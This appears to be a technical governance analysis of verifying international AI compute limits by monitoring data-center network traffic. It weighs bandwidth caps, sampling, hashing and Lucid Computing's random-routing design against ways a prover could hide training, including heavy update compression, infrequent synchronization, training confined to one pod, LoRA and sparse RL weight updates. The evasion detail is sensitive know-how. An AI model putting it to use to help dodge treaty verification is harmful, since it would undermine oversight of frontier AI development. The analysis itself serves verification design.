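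A failed check isn't always proof of cheating. GPUs round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly and sometimes change a word in the model's answer. Cankaya proposes that the prover record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya argues that another computer could then reproduce the arithmetic exactly, and a demonstration did so for a model with about 4 billion weights. Hardware faults would still cause occasional mismatches, so the parties would need to agree on how to investigate them.

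### How many samples are enough

If a fraction p of the records is false, and every check of a false record exposes it, then n random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives an example in which 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching a prover that had misreported 0.1% of its records. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data center.

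But p is the violation's share of the records, which may be quite different from its share of the computing. Suppose again that a pod sends a 16 GB update each hour over a link that also carries customer traffic from 256 GPUs. The update is a little over 4% of the data. If the records are all the same size, 100 random checks would have about a 99% chance of including part of the update.

If the prover compressed the update a hundredfold, as Scher and Thiergart assume a skilled cheater could, the update's share of traffic would fall below 0.05%. The verifier would then need about 6,500 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. The verifier could spread these checks over the whole training run, since the share would be about the same every hour. A violation that uses a lot of computing but sends very little data is therefore harder to find by sampling traffic, as it is by counting bytes.

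### Why training is harder to check

For inference, the tap can sit outside a fairly small pod. The heaviest traffic stays within the pod, while the requests and answers, which are the most informative about the workload, cross the monitored link. A large training run doesn't fit inside such a pod, so according to Cankaya, the verifier could either draw the boundary around the entire training cluster or tap the links that carry synchronizations and saved copies of the model.

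Tapping those links produces far too much data to keep. Baker and colleagues point out that a link carrying 100 GB per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. The prover could try to recreate the data when the verifier asks for it, but even a tiny error would change the hash. nacicankaya suggests that the taps could take occasional random samples and store the sampled numbers themselves. Taps on the storage network would have less traffic to handle and could record which datasets the chips read and when they saved a copy of the model.

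With two consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the model), the verifier can rerun the training between them and see whether the first turns into the second. However, a prover might write a fake training program that copies in weights prepared earlier, or join records from different runs. Baker and colleagues discuss several defenses, such as requiring random starting weights and a random order of training data, and checking whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it saw most recently. Researchers have tested these defenses only to a limited extent. A random order is also impossible when the model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning.

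*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* avoids much of this difficulty by proposing to monitor only the links between the data center and the outside world. This is meant to stop the prover from getting the results of secret training out unnoticed, though it would not directly prevent the training. For example, if the prover used a secretly trained model to answer outside requests, the declared model should fail to reproduce the answers.

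The proposed gateway also rewrites some packet headers and changes packet timing, because the prover could use either to carry hidden messages. That would erase some of the patterns that traffic analysis relies on. A verifier who wanted both kinds of evidence would have to record the timing before the packets reached the gateway.

### Showing that nothing else ran

Even if every sampled record matches its hash, the verifier still has to establish that the chips ran the declared program and nothing else. Baker and colleagues outline an approach that uses taps close to the chips to sample all the data going in and out, including kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. The verifier would rerun some kernels on trusted machines to confirm that the chips' instructions do what their maker claims. It would then analyze the kernels and the other data to check that the cluster ran only the declared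 code, a step the paper calls "an unsolved problem".

They suggest two ways to attempt it. The verifier could use the declared code to predict which kernels and data it should produce, then compare these with the samples. Or it could try to reconstruct the original code from the samples. Both are difficult because very different programs can use the same kernels. For instance, multiplying two tables of numbers is a large part of both training and inference, so confirming that a multiplication is correct does little to identify the program it came from.

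Cankaya's approach depends less on reconstructing the program, because it checks whether the declared work explains all the traffic leaving the pod. But much of the traffic on that link is commands, file transfers and other routine communication. Cankaya leaves open how much of it the prover could be required to explain, and what engineering compromises that would involve.

A complete and accurate record would also let the verifier estimate training compute much more directly than traffic would, by calculating the FLOP for each declared run from the code, model size and amount of data. Without a solution to the problem that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier would need separate evidence of how busy the chips had been. Cankaya proposes comparing a simulation of the prover's hardware with the amount of work the hardware actually produced, but the draft does not yet give a method.

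## From bytes sent to a bound on training compute

To turn a byte count into an upper limit on training compute, a verifier has to know how much arithmetic a pod can do for each byte it sends. When every pod holds a complete copy of the model, four numbers determine this ratio: the number of weights in the model (N), the number of bytes needed to send one value (b), the number of tokens a pod processes in each training step (B), and the number of steps between synchronizations (H).

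Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for every token, two to run the token through the model and four to calculate the gradients. This is the standard approximation, which Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, also uses. A pod therefore does 6NBH FLOP between one synchronization and the next. In a ring all-reduce it then sends just under two copies of its updates, or about 2Nb bytes. Dividing the first by the second gives:

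6NBH / 2Nb = 3BH / b FLOP per byte

Model size cancels out because a model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as much arithmetic per token, but its updates are also ten times as large. A byte total bounds training compute only if the verifier can establish upper limits on B and H and a lower limit on b.

If the pods send their updates to a central server, as Scher and Thiergart assume, each pod sends one copy and gets one back. Each byte sent then permits 6BH/b FLOP, which is somewhat better for the prover than a ring. Each byte permits fewer FLOP if the model is a "mixture of experts", because such a model uses only some of its weights for each token, but the pods still have to synchronize all of them. If the model uses a tenth of its weights per token, each byte permits only a tenth as many FLOP.

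### What limits B and H

The limit on B comes from diminishing returns. When batches are small, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps needed to reach a given quality, so the pods do the same total work and synchronize half as often. Beyond a certain size, extra tokens in each batch add little information about how to change the weights, so the run needs more data in total. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) defines the critical batch size as the largest batch that takes at most 20% more steps than perfect halving would predict. For models with fewer than a billion weights, it suggests 512 to 2,048 sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 260,000 to 1 million tokens.

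They also found that the critical size depends mostly on how much data the model trains on. With the same data, doubling the number of weights raised it by only about 6%. At the commonly recommended 20 tokens per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would train on 1.4 trillion tokens, and their curve gives a critical batch of about 9 million tokens. Schaipp's fitted formula for a slightly different quantity, the batch that produces the best model from a fixed amount of data, gives about 5 million. Both figures are long extrapolations from smaller runs.

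All the pods in a run share this allowance. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) describes DiLoCo as splitting one global batch evenly among the copies of the model. If the ceiling is 9 million tokens, nine pods can process 1 million each per step, but 90 pods can process only 100,000 each, so each byte permits a tenth as much training.

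The ceiling also varies with the training method and during the run. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost no loss of quality from batches of 2 million tokens in a run on 10.4 billion tokens. That is about twice the critical size that the curve from Zhang, Morwani and colleagues gives for so little data. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that the critical size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. It also reports that starting with small batches and enlarging them trained a slightly better model with 1 billion weights in 43% fewer steps. With H unchanged, that would also mean 43% fewer synchronizations. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training.

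H has a limit because copies that train separately drift apart. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, explain that this makes the average of their changes a poorer substitute for the update that closely synchronized training would have made. The damage grows with both H and the number of copies, although a more elaborate way of combining the changes can reduce it.

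So far the decline looks gradual. *LACCO* (2026) tests DiLoCo on a model with 134 million weights. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was lowest at H = 10, at 2.959, and rose to 3.016 at H = 75. A prover could therefore synchronize 7.5 times less often with a loss about 2% higher, and could probably recover some of that increase by training for longer. Scher and Thiergart cite a model with 1.1 billion weights that did slightly worse at H = 125 than with ordinary training, and worse again at H = 500. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) models the penalty as growing with the logarithm of H, but the underlying experiments used models with at most 16 billion weights.

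The best H also changes during training. Updates are smaller late in a run, so the copies can go longer without synchronizing. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the interval during training and needed 27% fewer synchronizations than DiLoCo with a fixed interval. A verifier who assumed a fixed H would have to allow for this variation.

### A model with 70 billion weights

Suppose a prover trains a model with 70 billion weights on several pods, with b = 2, B = 1 million and H = 500. Each pod is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Lucid Computing's 2026 design brief, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, puts the rack's training throughput at 2.88 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

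Between synchronizations, a pod does 6 × 70 billion × 1 million × 500 = 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which takes 729 seconds. It then has to send 280 GB. Sending that much every 729 seconds requires an average of 384 MB per second, and the pod can do 750 million FLOP for each byte it sends.

Under a cap of 1 Gb/s (125 MB per second), each transfer takes 2,240 seconds, so the run takes about three times as long as it would without the cap. Under the 1 Mb/s cap that Scher and Thiergart suggested, each transfer takes 26 days and the run takes about 3,000 times as long.

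These factors assume that the pods keep computing during the transfer. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) notes that this does little harm to the model if the updates arrive only a few steps late. Here they would arrive hundreds of steps late, which would probably do more harm. If the pods stopped and waited instead, the 1 Gb/s cap would slow training by a factor of about four.

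The same numbers give an upper bound on training compute. In 90 days, a 1 Gb/s link can carry 972 TB in each direction, which at 750 million FLOP per byte permits 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The rack can do at most 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, so the cap lowers the verifier's upper bound by only a factor of three. At 1 Mb/s, the limit would be 7.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a far tighter bound than the verifier could get from the number of chips.

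Every assumption matters in direct proportion:

| Change to the example | Slowdown at 1 Gb/s | Slowdown at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 3,100 |
| Central server in place of a ring | 1.5 | 1,500 |
| H = 50 | 31 | 31,000 |
| B = 100,000 | 31 | 31,000 |
| Updates compressed to 4 bits per value | None | 770 |
| Updates compressed a hundredfold | None | 31 |

The shared batch limits what the prover gains from adding pods. One rack alone would need 24 days to train this model on 1.4 trillion tokens. Five racks sharing a batch of 5 million tokens would take 5 days without a cap and 15 days under the 1 Gb/s cap. Fifty racks sharing the same batch would also take 15 days under the cap, because each would process only 100,000 tokens per step and spend nearly all its time waiting for the link.

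But the critical batch size limits B only if the prover is unwilling to waste compute, and a government in a hurry might accept the waste. The fifty racks could each keep processing 1 million tokens per step, for a total batch of 50 million. The curve from Zhang, Morwani and colleagues implies that the run would need roughly twice as much data, but it would finish in about three days. This assumes that fifty copies could train separately for 500 steps at a time without losing much quality, which the experiments on H make doubtful.

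### When the model does not fit in a pod

During training, a pod has to store the weights, their gradients and the running averages that the software uses to choose each update. If a pod has too little memory for all this, the prover can use pipeline parallelism, which divides the layers into S stages on different pods. Every token then crosses each boundary between stages twice, once as intermediate results (activations) and once as gradients.

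Each crossing carries d numbers, where d is the width of the model. A pod in the middle of the pipeline does 6N/S FLOP per token and sends 2db bytes, so it does 3N/(Sdb) FLOP per byte sent. For a mixture-of-experts model, N here counts only the weights that each token uses. B and H no longer appear because the pods must send this traffic for every token, however rarely they synchronize their updates.

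The ratio now depends on the shape of the model. To get the most FLOP from each byte, a prover wants to fit as many weights as possible on each pod and keep the model as narrow as possible. Scher and Thiergart point out that width has grown more slowly than total size in frontier models, so a larger model tends to get more FLOP from each byte if its stages also grow. Limiting the memory in each pod stops the stages from growing.

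### Lucid Computing's design

Lucid Computing, a company developing the system it describes, bases its design on this second case. The company aims to make it uneconomical to train a model much larger than those the pods already serve, not to stop all training.

Each pod is just big enough to serve a current frontier model, which has 6 trillion weights by the brief's estimate. A rack of 72 GB200s has 13.5 TB of fast GPU memory, enough to run such a model. Training a model ten times as large would take about 480 TB even with compact number formats, so a single copy would need at least 36 racks. If the prover also used the slower memory attached to the racks' CPUs, 16 racks would be enough.

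The cap on each rack's external link is 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over a minute. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack can read at most 450,000 tokens of text per second, or 5 to 6 MB per second with web formatting. Requests with many images could bring that to 30 to 60 MB per second, and the brief allows at least twice that. This cap is a thousand times looser than Scher and Thiergart's, partly because the rack is much faster than their pod and partly because Lucid Computing allows for images.

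Requests reach the racks only through a router that picks a rack at random, which is meant to stop the racks from forming a pipeline. An outside program can collect the output of the rack that holds the first stage, but it can't choose which rack receives that output next. If one rack in 16 holds the second stage, the program has to send the data about 16 times on average, and the failed attempts use up the other racks' capacity.

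This arrangement also restricts honest operators. Racks could not search the web or run code for a customer. They also could not store a conversation between messages, since the next message would probably go to a different rack. Other machines would do that work and resend the whole conversation with every request. Lucid Computing expects text services to adapt with modest changes, but says fine-tuning and interactive research would become much harder.

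The brief estimates the slowdown for a hypothetical mixture of experts with 60 trillion weights, of which each token uses about 4 trillion. Without restrictions, the system would process 12,000 tokens per second for each rack. With 16 stages, every token makes 30 crossings of about 32 KB each, so each rack would have to receive almost 12 GB per second. The cap alone would slow the run by a factor of about 90, and random routing would multiply that by 16, to about 1,500. Lucid Computing then assumes that the prover compresses the activations fourfold, which reduces the slowdown to about 370. This case is the basis for the claim that the design would slow such a run at least 350 times. Ordinary training methods would be slowed by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

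### Testing the factor of 350

The brief acknowledges that this number has little support. An AI research tool generated the appendix with the calculations, and the appendix describes them as engineering estimates rather than proofs. When the brief came out, nobody had built the system or tried to defeat it. The company also has an interest in the answer. The main figures follow from the stated formula, so the assumptions deserve more scrutiny than the arithmetic.

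In the appendix, the slowdown falls from 350 to about 140 with eightfold compression and an unusually narrow model, so 350 is not a lower bound. The appendix's summary gives 100 as the lower bound.

Any factor above about 100 depends on the router. According to the appendix, an operator who could choose which racks sit behind which router could fill a whole group with copies of the same stage. Any rack in the group would then be a correct destination, so choosing one at random would do no harm. That would leave only the cap, which gives a factor of 90 to 220 without compression, depending on the number of stages, or about 25 with compression.

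As a remedy, Lucid Computing proposes that an auditor assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them, perhaps weekly. After each reshuffle, the prover would have to reload the racks through the capped links, which would take 30 to 70 hours by the appendix's estimate. That would leave about 100 to 138 hours of a 168-hour week for training, so weekly reshuffling would multiply the slowdown by only 1.2 to 1.7, raising it from a factor of 25 to at most about 40. To restore the full routing penalty, the auditor would have to reshuffle faster than the prover could reload, for example every day.

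Compression is the other weak point, as the table shows for a model split into 16 stages. The last two rows extend Lucid Computing's formula to stronger compression.

| Compression of activations | Slowdown if random routing works | Slowdown from the cap alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 90 |
| Fourfold | 370 | 25 |
| Eightfold | 190 | 12 |
| Hundredfold | 15 | None |

Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) report in *Subspace Networks* that they achieved hundredfold compression without harming training, on models with billions of weights and connections as slow as 80 Mb/s. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports that a public training run has used this method. It is unknown whether the method would work on a model thousands of times larger. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains that activations are harder to compress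 than weight updates because errors in the updates can average out across copies of the model, while errors in activations interfere with the calculation itself. *ResBM* (2026) also describes compressing activations as the harder problem. Lucid Computing's limit of four to eight times is therefore defensible as a guess about a 60-trillion-weight model, but it doesn't account for hundredfold compression, the strongest published claim.

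The routing penalty also shrinks if the prover trains a smaller model. A model twice the size of the current frontier, with the same width and the same share of weights in use, would fit on four racks. About one in three messages would then reach a useful rack. With fourfold compression, training would slow by a factor of about 75.

The second case does not apply to still smaller models. By Lucid Computing's memory figures, one rack could hold everything needed to train a model with about 1.7 trillion weights. The prover could then put a full copy on each rack and synchronize rarely, as in the example with 70 billion weights. The router would barely interfere, because an outside server could average the updates and every rack would need the same result. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, with B = 1 million and H = 500, training would again slow by a factor of about three,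 or 1.5 with the server.

The brief puts models that fit in one pod outside its scope, but adds that the cap and router would still prevent such runs from spreading efficiently over many pods. That claim seems too strong, because at least a handful of racks would still serve the prover better than a single rack, despite a slowdown by a factor of 1.5 to three.

How much any of these factors matters depends on how many chips the prover has. Lucid Computing calculates that its 60-trillion-weight run would take 110 rack-years without restrictions. With 10,000 racks, it would take about four years at a slowdown of 370 and about 100 days at a slowdown of 25. Ten thousand racks hold 720,000 GPUs, which the brief describes as several times more than the largest disclosed cluster for training a single model. This would be an enormous diversion of resources, but under a treaty covering all of a country's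 AI data centers, the verifier would have to rule out diversions of this kind.

The simplest way to strengthen the design would be to lower the cap. Most of the 1 Gb/s is for images. A rack that served only text would need only 12 MB per second, about a tenth of the proposed cap, and capping it at that rate would make every factor above ten times larger.

### What mathematicians have proved

A verifier would not need to guess B, H or compression if someone could prove that training requires a minimum amount of communication. Researchers have proved many such results for distributed optimization, in which several machines work together to find the lowest value of a function. Training is an example, with the loss as the function and the weights as its variables.

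In *Towards Tight Communication Lower Bounds for Distributed Optimisation*, Alistarh and Korhonen (2020) prove a lower bound on the bits that machines must send when each holds a different function and together they have to minimize the sum. The total must grow at least in proportion to the number of machines times the number of variables, multiplied by a logarithm that depends on the required accuracy. This holds for any method, including ones not yet invented. But the bound is on the total for the entire calculation, and for a language model that is something like a few bytes per weight from each machine. A pod in the 70-billion-weight example sends about that much in a single synchronization, and it would synchronize 560 times in a five-pod run.

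Another difference from a training run is that the machines in the proof have to communicate, because each holds information the others don't. Pods in a data center can all have the same training data, and one pod could do the whole run alone without sending anything. *Communication Complexity of Distributed Convex Learning and Optimization* (2015) gives a minimum number of communication rounds that falls to zero as the machines' individual problems become identical.

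Small changes in the assumptions can alter such results enormously. *Tight Lower Bounds for Binary First-Order Oracles for Convex Optimization* (2025) recounts an early theorem by Tsitsiklis and Luo that a problem with d variables requires d² bits if machines must send each number in full, starting from its leading digits. Without that condition, their argument gives only d bits. For 70 billion variables, d² bits is about 600 billion gigabytes, while d bits is less than 9 gigabytes. Since compression avoids sending numbers in full, the verifier could rely only on the d-bit bound.

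The result closest to the verifier's question concerns speed. *The Min-Max Complexity of Distributed Stochastic Convex Optimization with Intermittent Communication* (Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues, 2021) studies machines that all draw on the same data, work separately for a number of steps and then communicate, as pods do in low-communication training. It proves that, in the worst case, no method can do much better than the better of two simple ones. In one, the machines use all their separate work to compute a single large-batch update per round. In the other, one machine does every step and the rest do nothing.

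If language models behaved like this worst case, a large H would be of little use. In each round of communication, the pods could either combine their work but make only one step of progress, or make many steps but gain nothing from having more than one pod. A cap on the link would then impose a limit on training speed that no method could avoid.

However, the theorem is about convex functions, which have a single valley, and a language model's loss has a far more complicated shape. *The Minimax Complexity of Distributed Optimization* (Woodworth, 2021) proves related limits for some non-convex functions, but both results describe the hardest function in a class, and training a language model may be much easier. For quadratic functions, whose valleys have the simplest curved shape, one round of communication is enough. The theorem is also about the number of rounds rather than bytes, so it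 places no limit on compression.

Woodworth and colleagues present the result as a guide to finding better methods. They list properties that would let an algorithm beat the bound, such as curvature that changes only gradually, and note that some methods already do better in practice on particular problems. DiLoCo's success with dozens or hundreds of steps between synchronizations suggests that language models have some such property, but no theorem yet establishes how large H could become.

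## Training that sends little and inference that sends much

No one has proved how little traffic a training run can send, so a verifier has to rely on what developers have managed so far. They have already cut training traffic a great deal, and some ways of serving models now produce as much traffic as training. Both changes narrow the gap between training and inference traffic that a byte count depends on. Recording the same link in more detail helps in only some of these cases.

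### Fewer bytes for the same compute

The best-known recent figures come from Google DeepMind. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reports that training across eight data centers needs 0.84 Gb/s with a new version of DiLoCo, compared with 198 Gb/s for ordinary data parallelism. These figures come from a simulation that, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, assumes a model with 5 billion weights, one-second training steps, and chips that spend 95% of their time computing.

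The method divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronizes one after each step, so it sends each weight's changes only once every 24 steps. It also sends 4 bits per value instead of 16. Together, these changes reduce the bytes by a factor of 96. The bandwidth falls by a factor of 236 because the new method also gives each transfer more time, letting it continue during two steps of computation. But that extra time makes no difference to a byte counter. Using the paper's formula for a ring all-reduce, each data center would send an average of about 133 Gb/s with ordinary training and 1.4 Gb/s with the new method. (The second average is higher than 0.84 Gb/s, apparently because the simulation gives the bandwidth for one transfer when two are always in progress.)

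The savings reduce quality only slightly. In real training runs, Douillard reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for ordinary training. The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. But simple rounding can't go much further. In a test on a smaller model, rounding updates to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09%, while rounding them to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

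A team at Covenant AI got around that limit by sending only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using volunteers' chips connected over the internet. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, most with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Each participant trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then sent 64 of every 4,096 values in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Each participant saved the unsent values and added them to later updates.

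Each participant therefore uploaded about 2 GB per round. It did about 2.6 billion FLOP per byte uploaded, more than three times the figure in the earlier example with 70 billion weights. Sending 16-bit updates after every step would have required about 2,200 times as many bytes. Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s cap was based on a 10,000-fold reduction, which was a rough guess at the time but now looks reasonable.

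Incoming traffic was much heavier than outgoing traffic, because each participant downloaded the updates from all the others. With 20 participants, each downloaded about 38 GB per round. Under a 1 Mb/s cap, the upload would take over four hours and the download three and a half days, so the download would slow the run by a factor of about 250. A server that combined and recompressed the updates could reduce the amount each participant downloads. Under Lucid Computing's proposed cap of 1 Gb/s, the download would take five minutes and could overlap with the next 20 minutes of training.

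Packet-level analysis of these links would help only a little. The Google DeepMind team made the fragments similar in size to avoid bursts. One fragment remained much larger because it held the table that converts tokens into numbers, and a verifier with per-second readings might notice it recurring every 24 steps. But the team also tested splitting such tables, and the model performed about as well, so a prover could probably remove this sign. In the Covenant AI run, participants exchanged updates through a commercial storage service, so connection records would show traffic to that service rather than to other participants.

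These runs are still small compared with those of the leading companies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest earlier ones at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of the time. Rahman gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for the Covenant AI model. The compute used in such runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies can't assemble enough chips. A government with its own data centers wouldn't have that problem.

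### Rahman's model of secret distributed training

Rahman asks what a well-funded developer could train across many small, unreported sites in up to two years. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips and an ordinary 100 Mb/s internet connection. Rahman starts with the total arithmetic the chips can do, then reduces it to account for infrequent synchronization, compression, and the differences that develop between copies of the AI model. A separate adjustment applies if the developer has to train a model that is too small for the available compute, since a small model makes poor use of a very long run.

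By this calculation, two sites with $1.6 million of hardware could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Exceeding 10²⁵ would take 34 sites and $31 million, and exceeding 10²⁶ would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need 625 sites, and only 15% of their arithmetic would be useful training. The 10²⁶ run would be equivalent to only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of well-planned training, so it would break a legal limit without producing as good a model as 10²⁶ FLOP suggests.

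The cost also depends on bandwidth:

| Bandwidth at each site | Sites needed for 10²⁵ FLOP | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 16 | $13 million |
| 100 Mb/s | 34 | $31 million |
| 30 Mb/s | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 Mb/s | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

Rahman nevertheless considers bandwidth caps and monitoring by internet providers poor defenses against a state, because a secret site can buy fast broadband like anyone else and its owner can vary the traffic without slowing the training. These objections apply to sites the verifier hasn't found. At a declared data center, the verifier can put a meter or a limiter on every link, and the table supports setting a low cap there. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gb/s to 100 Mb/s only doubles or triples the cost of the run, but cutting it from 30 to 10 Mb/s multiplies the cost by more than 20.

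The exact figures are uncertain because Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to runs with up to 250 times as many. Rahman originally assumed 16-fold compression, then raised this to 150-fold after the Covenant AI run. This suggests that a verifier's assumptions about how many bytes training sends could quickly become outdated.

To counter hidden sites, Rahman recommends a register of chips that can report their location, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and a limit on memory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, has added the memory limit to its proposed international agreement. Before that, the agreement required registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Separate machines counted as one cluster if the links between them exceeded 25 Gb/s, 250 times what the sites Rahman describes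 need, or if they worked together on one job, which inspectors would have to prove.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) keeps the bandwidth test and requires any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to be registered. With less memory at each site, a developer must either train a smaller model or split it among sites and send intermediate results between them. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret run and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper estimates a cost increase of about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

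### Training that never leaves the pod

If a whole run fits in one pod, only the training text coming in and the finished model going out have to cross the pod's boundary. At the 45 KB per second that Scher and Thiergart estimate for the text, the pod would carry about half the traffic that an honest pod needs to serve customers. Recording every packet at the boundary would not help, because the traffic that would reveal the training stays inside the pod.

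The size of the pod determines how much training a prover can hide this way. Rahman lists the peak speeds of several pods at 16-bit precision. The table assumes that training runs at 40% of those speeds.

| Pod | Training compute in 90 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 4.9 × 10²² FLOP | 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 256 H100s | 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

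In a year, the 256-chip pod could do about as much computation as was used to train DeepSeek-V3, and Google's pod could do more than was used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Halving the size of every pod would halve the largest training run that the meter could miss, which no improvement to the meter would do.

Smaller pods also make training across pods harder, because the prover needs more copies of the model or has to divide it among pods.

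Low traffic on a link can still be useful evidence when combined with another measurement. Suppose a pod that is said to serve customers uses full power but sends almost no answers. The mismatch would justify an inspection, and the verifier would need only a power meter and a byte counter to find it. However, the prover could hide the mismatch by sending meaningless text, which the verifier could detect only by checking the content.

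### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, and it may occupy most of the chips. Epoch AI reports that in INTELLECT-2, a distributed run by the company Prime Intellect, the machines writing the attempts used four times as much compute as those training the model. An estimate based only on traffic between the trainers would have missed about 80% of that run's compute. Whether inference compute counts toward a limit depends on how the treaty defines training.

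The machines writing the attempts need new weights as the model changes. A full 16-bit copy of a model with 7 billion weights is 14 GB. If the trainer sends one to each machine every 50 seconds, each machine receives 280 MB per second, which a byte counter would easily detect.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that nearly all of this data is redundant. The trainer stores its weights at 32-bit precision, but inference uses copies rounded to 16 bits. A change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight usually disappears in the rounding. Reinforcement learning makes such small changes that about 99% of the rounded weights stay the same after each step. Sending only the weights that changed cut the transfer from 14 GB to 140 MB, and the receiving machine still had an exact copy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026)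 also reports a roughly 100-fold reduction with no loss of accuracy.

The remaining traffic averages 2.8 MB per second. A 1 Mb/s cap would slow the updates enough to make each cycle 22 times longer. The prover could reduce this slowdown by sending updates less often. Miahi and Belilovsky found that fewer than 2% of the rounded weights changed over eight steps, so one update covering all eight would be at most about twice the size of a single-step update. The slowdown would then fall to a factor of about six. A 1 Gb/s cap would hardly affect the run, since even the original 140 MB update would take only about a second to send.

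These updates go one way, from the trainer to the machines doing inference. A verifier who treats two-way traffic as a sign of training and one-way traffic as model loading would therefore mistake them for model loading. Connection records would help more than a byte total because they show how often data is sent and where it goes. An honest operator might load a model once a day, while these updates arrive every minute or so. The text the inference machines write also goes back to a trainer rather than to thousands of customers. Packet sizes and exact arrival times would probably add little.

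If several trainers share the work, they must also synchronize with each other. Miahi and Belilovsky reduced each trainer's share of that exchange from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB every eight steps. But a prover could keep all the trainers in one pod and put only the inference elsewhere. The verifier would then see the weight updates and the text, but not the exchanges between trainers.

### LoRA

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. For each large table of weights, it adds two thin tables whose product is a correction to the original. If the original has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million weights. Two thin tables that are 16 numbers wide contain 262,000 in total, or 256 times fewer. If all the tables in a 70-billion-weight model had this shape, each synchronization would involve about 550 MB instead of 140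 GB, though this figure is calculated rather than measured. The prover could reduce the traffic further by synchronizing less often.

However, the prover may not need to send the updates. LoRA stores gradients and running averages only for the added weights, so it needs much less memory than ordinary training. A pod that can serve a model can therefore often fine-tune it too, perhaps with smaller batches. Lucid Computing proposes making each pod just big enough for inference, but this would do little to prevent such fine-tuning. Analyzing packets at the edge of the pod would not help the verifier either.

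This matters most for agreements that restrict changes to existing models. MIRI's proposal, for instance, would ban fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP. LoRA is much less useful for secretly training a frontier model from scratch, because it needs a capable model to start with.

### Inference that looks like training

Some inference produces so much internal traffic that anyone counting bytes in the wrong place would mistake it for training. The largest measured volumes come from cached context, the stored results of processing a prompt, which operators send from the machines that process the prompt to those that generate the answer.

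*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured this traffic for several models. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, eight GPUs running MiniMax-M2.5 produced about 60 Gb/s, or 0.94 GB per second for each GPU. Scher and Thiergart estimate that ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B sends 1.02 GB per second for each GPU, so counting bytes between the reading and writing machines would hardly distinguish the two.

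Newer hybrid designs send less data because they need much less working memory. A cluster of 512 GPUs reading prompts would send 3,800 Gb/s with MiniMax-M2.5 but 170 Gb/s with Ring-2.5-1T, a hybrid model. Even so, 128 GPUs running the hybrid model would send about 400 times as much data as the low-communication training that the 1 Mb/s cap was meant to stop.

Mixture-of-experts models create another kind of heavy traffic. In each layer, the software sends every token to a few small networks, called "experts", which may be on different chips, and then collects the results. DeepSeek-R1 has 61 layers and represents each token as 7,168 numbers. If each token visited just one expert on another chip in each layer, and each number took two bytes, the round trips would total about 1.7 MB per token. A GPU processing 10,000 tokens per second would then send about 17 GB per second, far more than copies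 of a model exchange in ordinary training.

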